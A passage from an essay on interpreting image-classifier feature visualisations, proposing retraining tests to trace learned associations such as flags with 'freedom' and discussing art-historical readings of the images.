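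Retraining can test where an association came from. To find out whether the images of confined people taught the fence classifier to respond to people, researchers could remove those images, retrain the classifier and re-score real photographs with and without a person. Training another copy without the same number of randomly chosen fence images would show how much losing any fence images matters. There are between 13 and 65 images of confined people, and Gonthier and colleagues' results suggest that separate training runs can differ considerably, so each version would need several runs.

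The test would be much easier for the freedom classifier. Training only the last layer with the usual loss can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, so runs that continue until the loss stops falling should end with nearly the same scores. One could remove the images that count as freedom only because of the tag "america", retrain, and measure how much adding an American flag to unrelated paintings raises the freedom score. If the flag's effect fell clearly more than it did after removing random images, that would trace the association to the tag. If the effect didn't change, the association might still come from the data, since images tagged "liberty" can contain the same flag.

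If the retrained classifier still recognised freedom in broken chains and open cages, it would have learned more than a national symbol. But it might only have learned several separate cues. Holding out one kind of symbol at a time would show whether the classifier can apply the label to a kind it wasn't trained to label that way. If it can, that would be evidence that it has learned a general association with the tags people choose. Whether that amounts to grasping freedom depends on what a concept is, which Boge and Freiesleben disagree about.

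### What the pictures are for

Even if a cultural reading always needs such checks, one reason to make the pictures is that they can serve as evidence about a network. *Feature Visualization* describes the method as a way to find out what a network, or part of one, is looking for. Probes and concept vectors need someone to name the concept first, whereas activation maximisation can turn up a word or object that nobody would have thought to test for, such as "Imbewu". But the constraints affect what turns up, and the result describes the strongest response, which may be untypical, as it was for the neuron that responds to flags at its maximum and to ethnicity below it.

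Offert and Bell also use the pictures as evidence about a dataset. People behind fences may appear in only about 3% of the class, and someone who looked at 20 of its images chosen at random would miss them 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A picture that exaggerates a rare motif shows the reader what to look for, and the reader can then check the training images for it. But a classifier amplifies what separates one class from another, so a motif common to all classes may never appear in the pictures. In a fine-tuned network, a motif may also come from the earlier training on ImageNet. Someone who wants to know what a collection contains can often sort or sample it directly.

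One approach from the humanities treats feature visualisations as objects to interpret. Offert argued in 2018 that each is only one of many a network could yield, and so is already an interpretation of the network. He considered their strangeness useful because art historians can read an ambiguous picture with the skills they use on paintings. On this view, historians also study the constraints and the viewer's expectations, much as someone studying a translation examines the translator's choices. These readings need not conflict with measurements of the network.

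Spratt makes a related case for involving art historians. The art historian Erwin Panofsky separated recognizing the objects and events in a picture from later identifying its subject and cultural meaning. Spratt places DeepDream and Grad-CAM at the recognition stage. When she ran a Grad-CAM program on El Greco's *Christ Healing the Blind*, it labelled the painting a carousel and marked places outside the central scene. It described a photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe clutching her collar as one of a man holding a mobile phone. Spratt blames training images of contemporary life. A historian who knows what the paintings and photographs depict can notice such errors.

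Interpretation cannot replace the checks, however, when a reading makes a claim about something other than the picture. "The portrait classifier relies on drapery" is a claim about the classifier's scores, and "the sunglasses reflect deserts" is a claim about photographs. Offert and Bell evidently accepted this when they gave up the desert reading, since they could have kept it as a perfectly good response to an ambiguous image.
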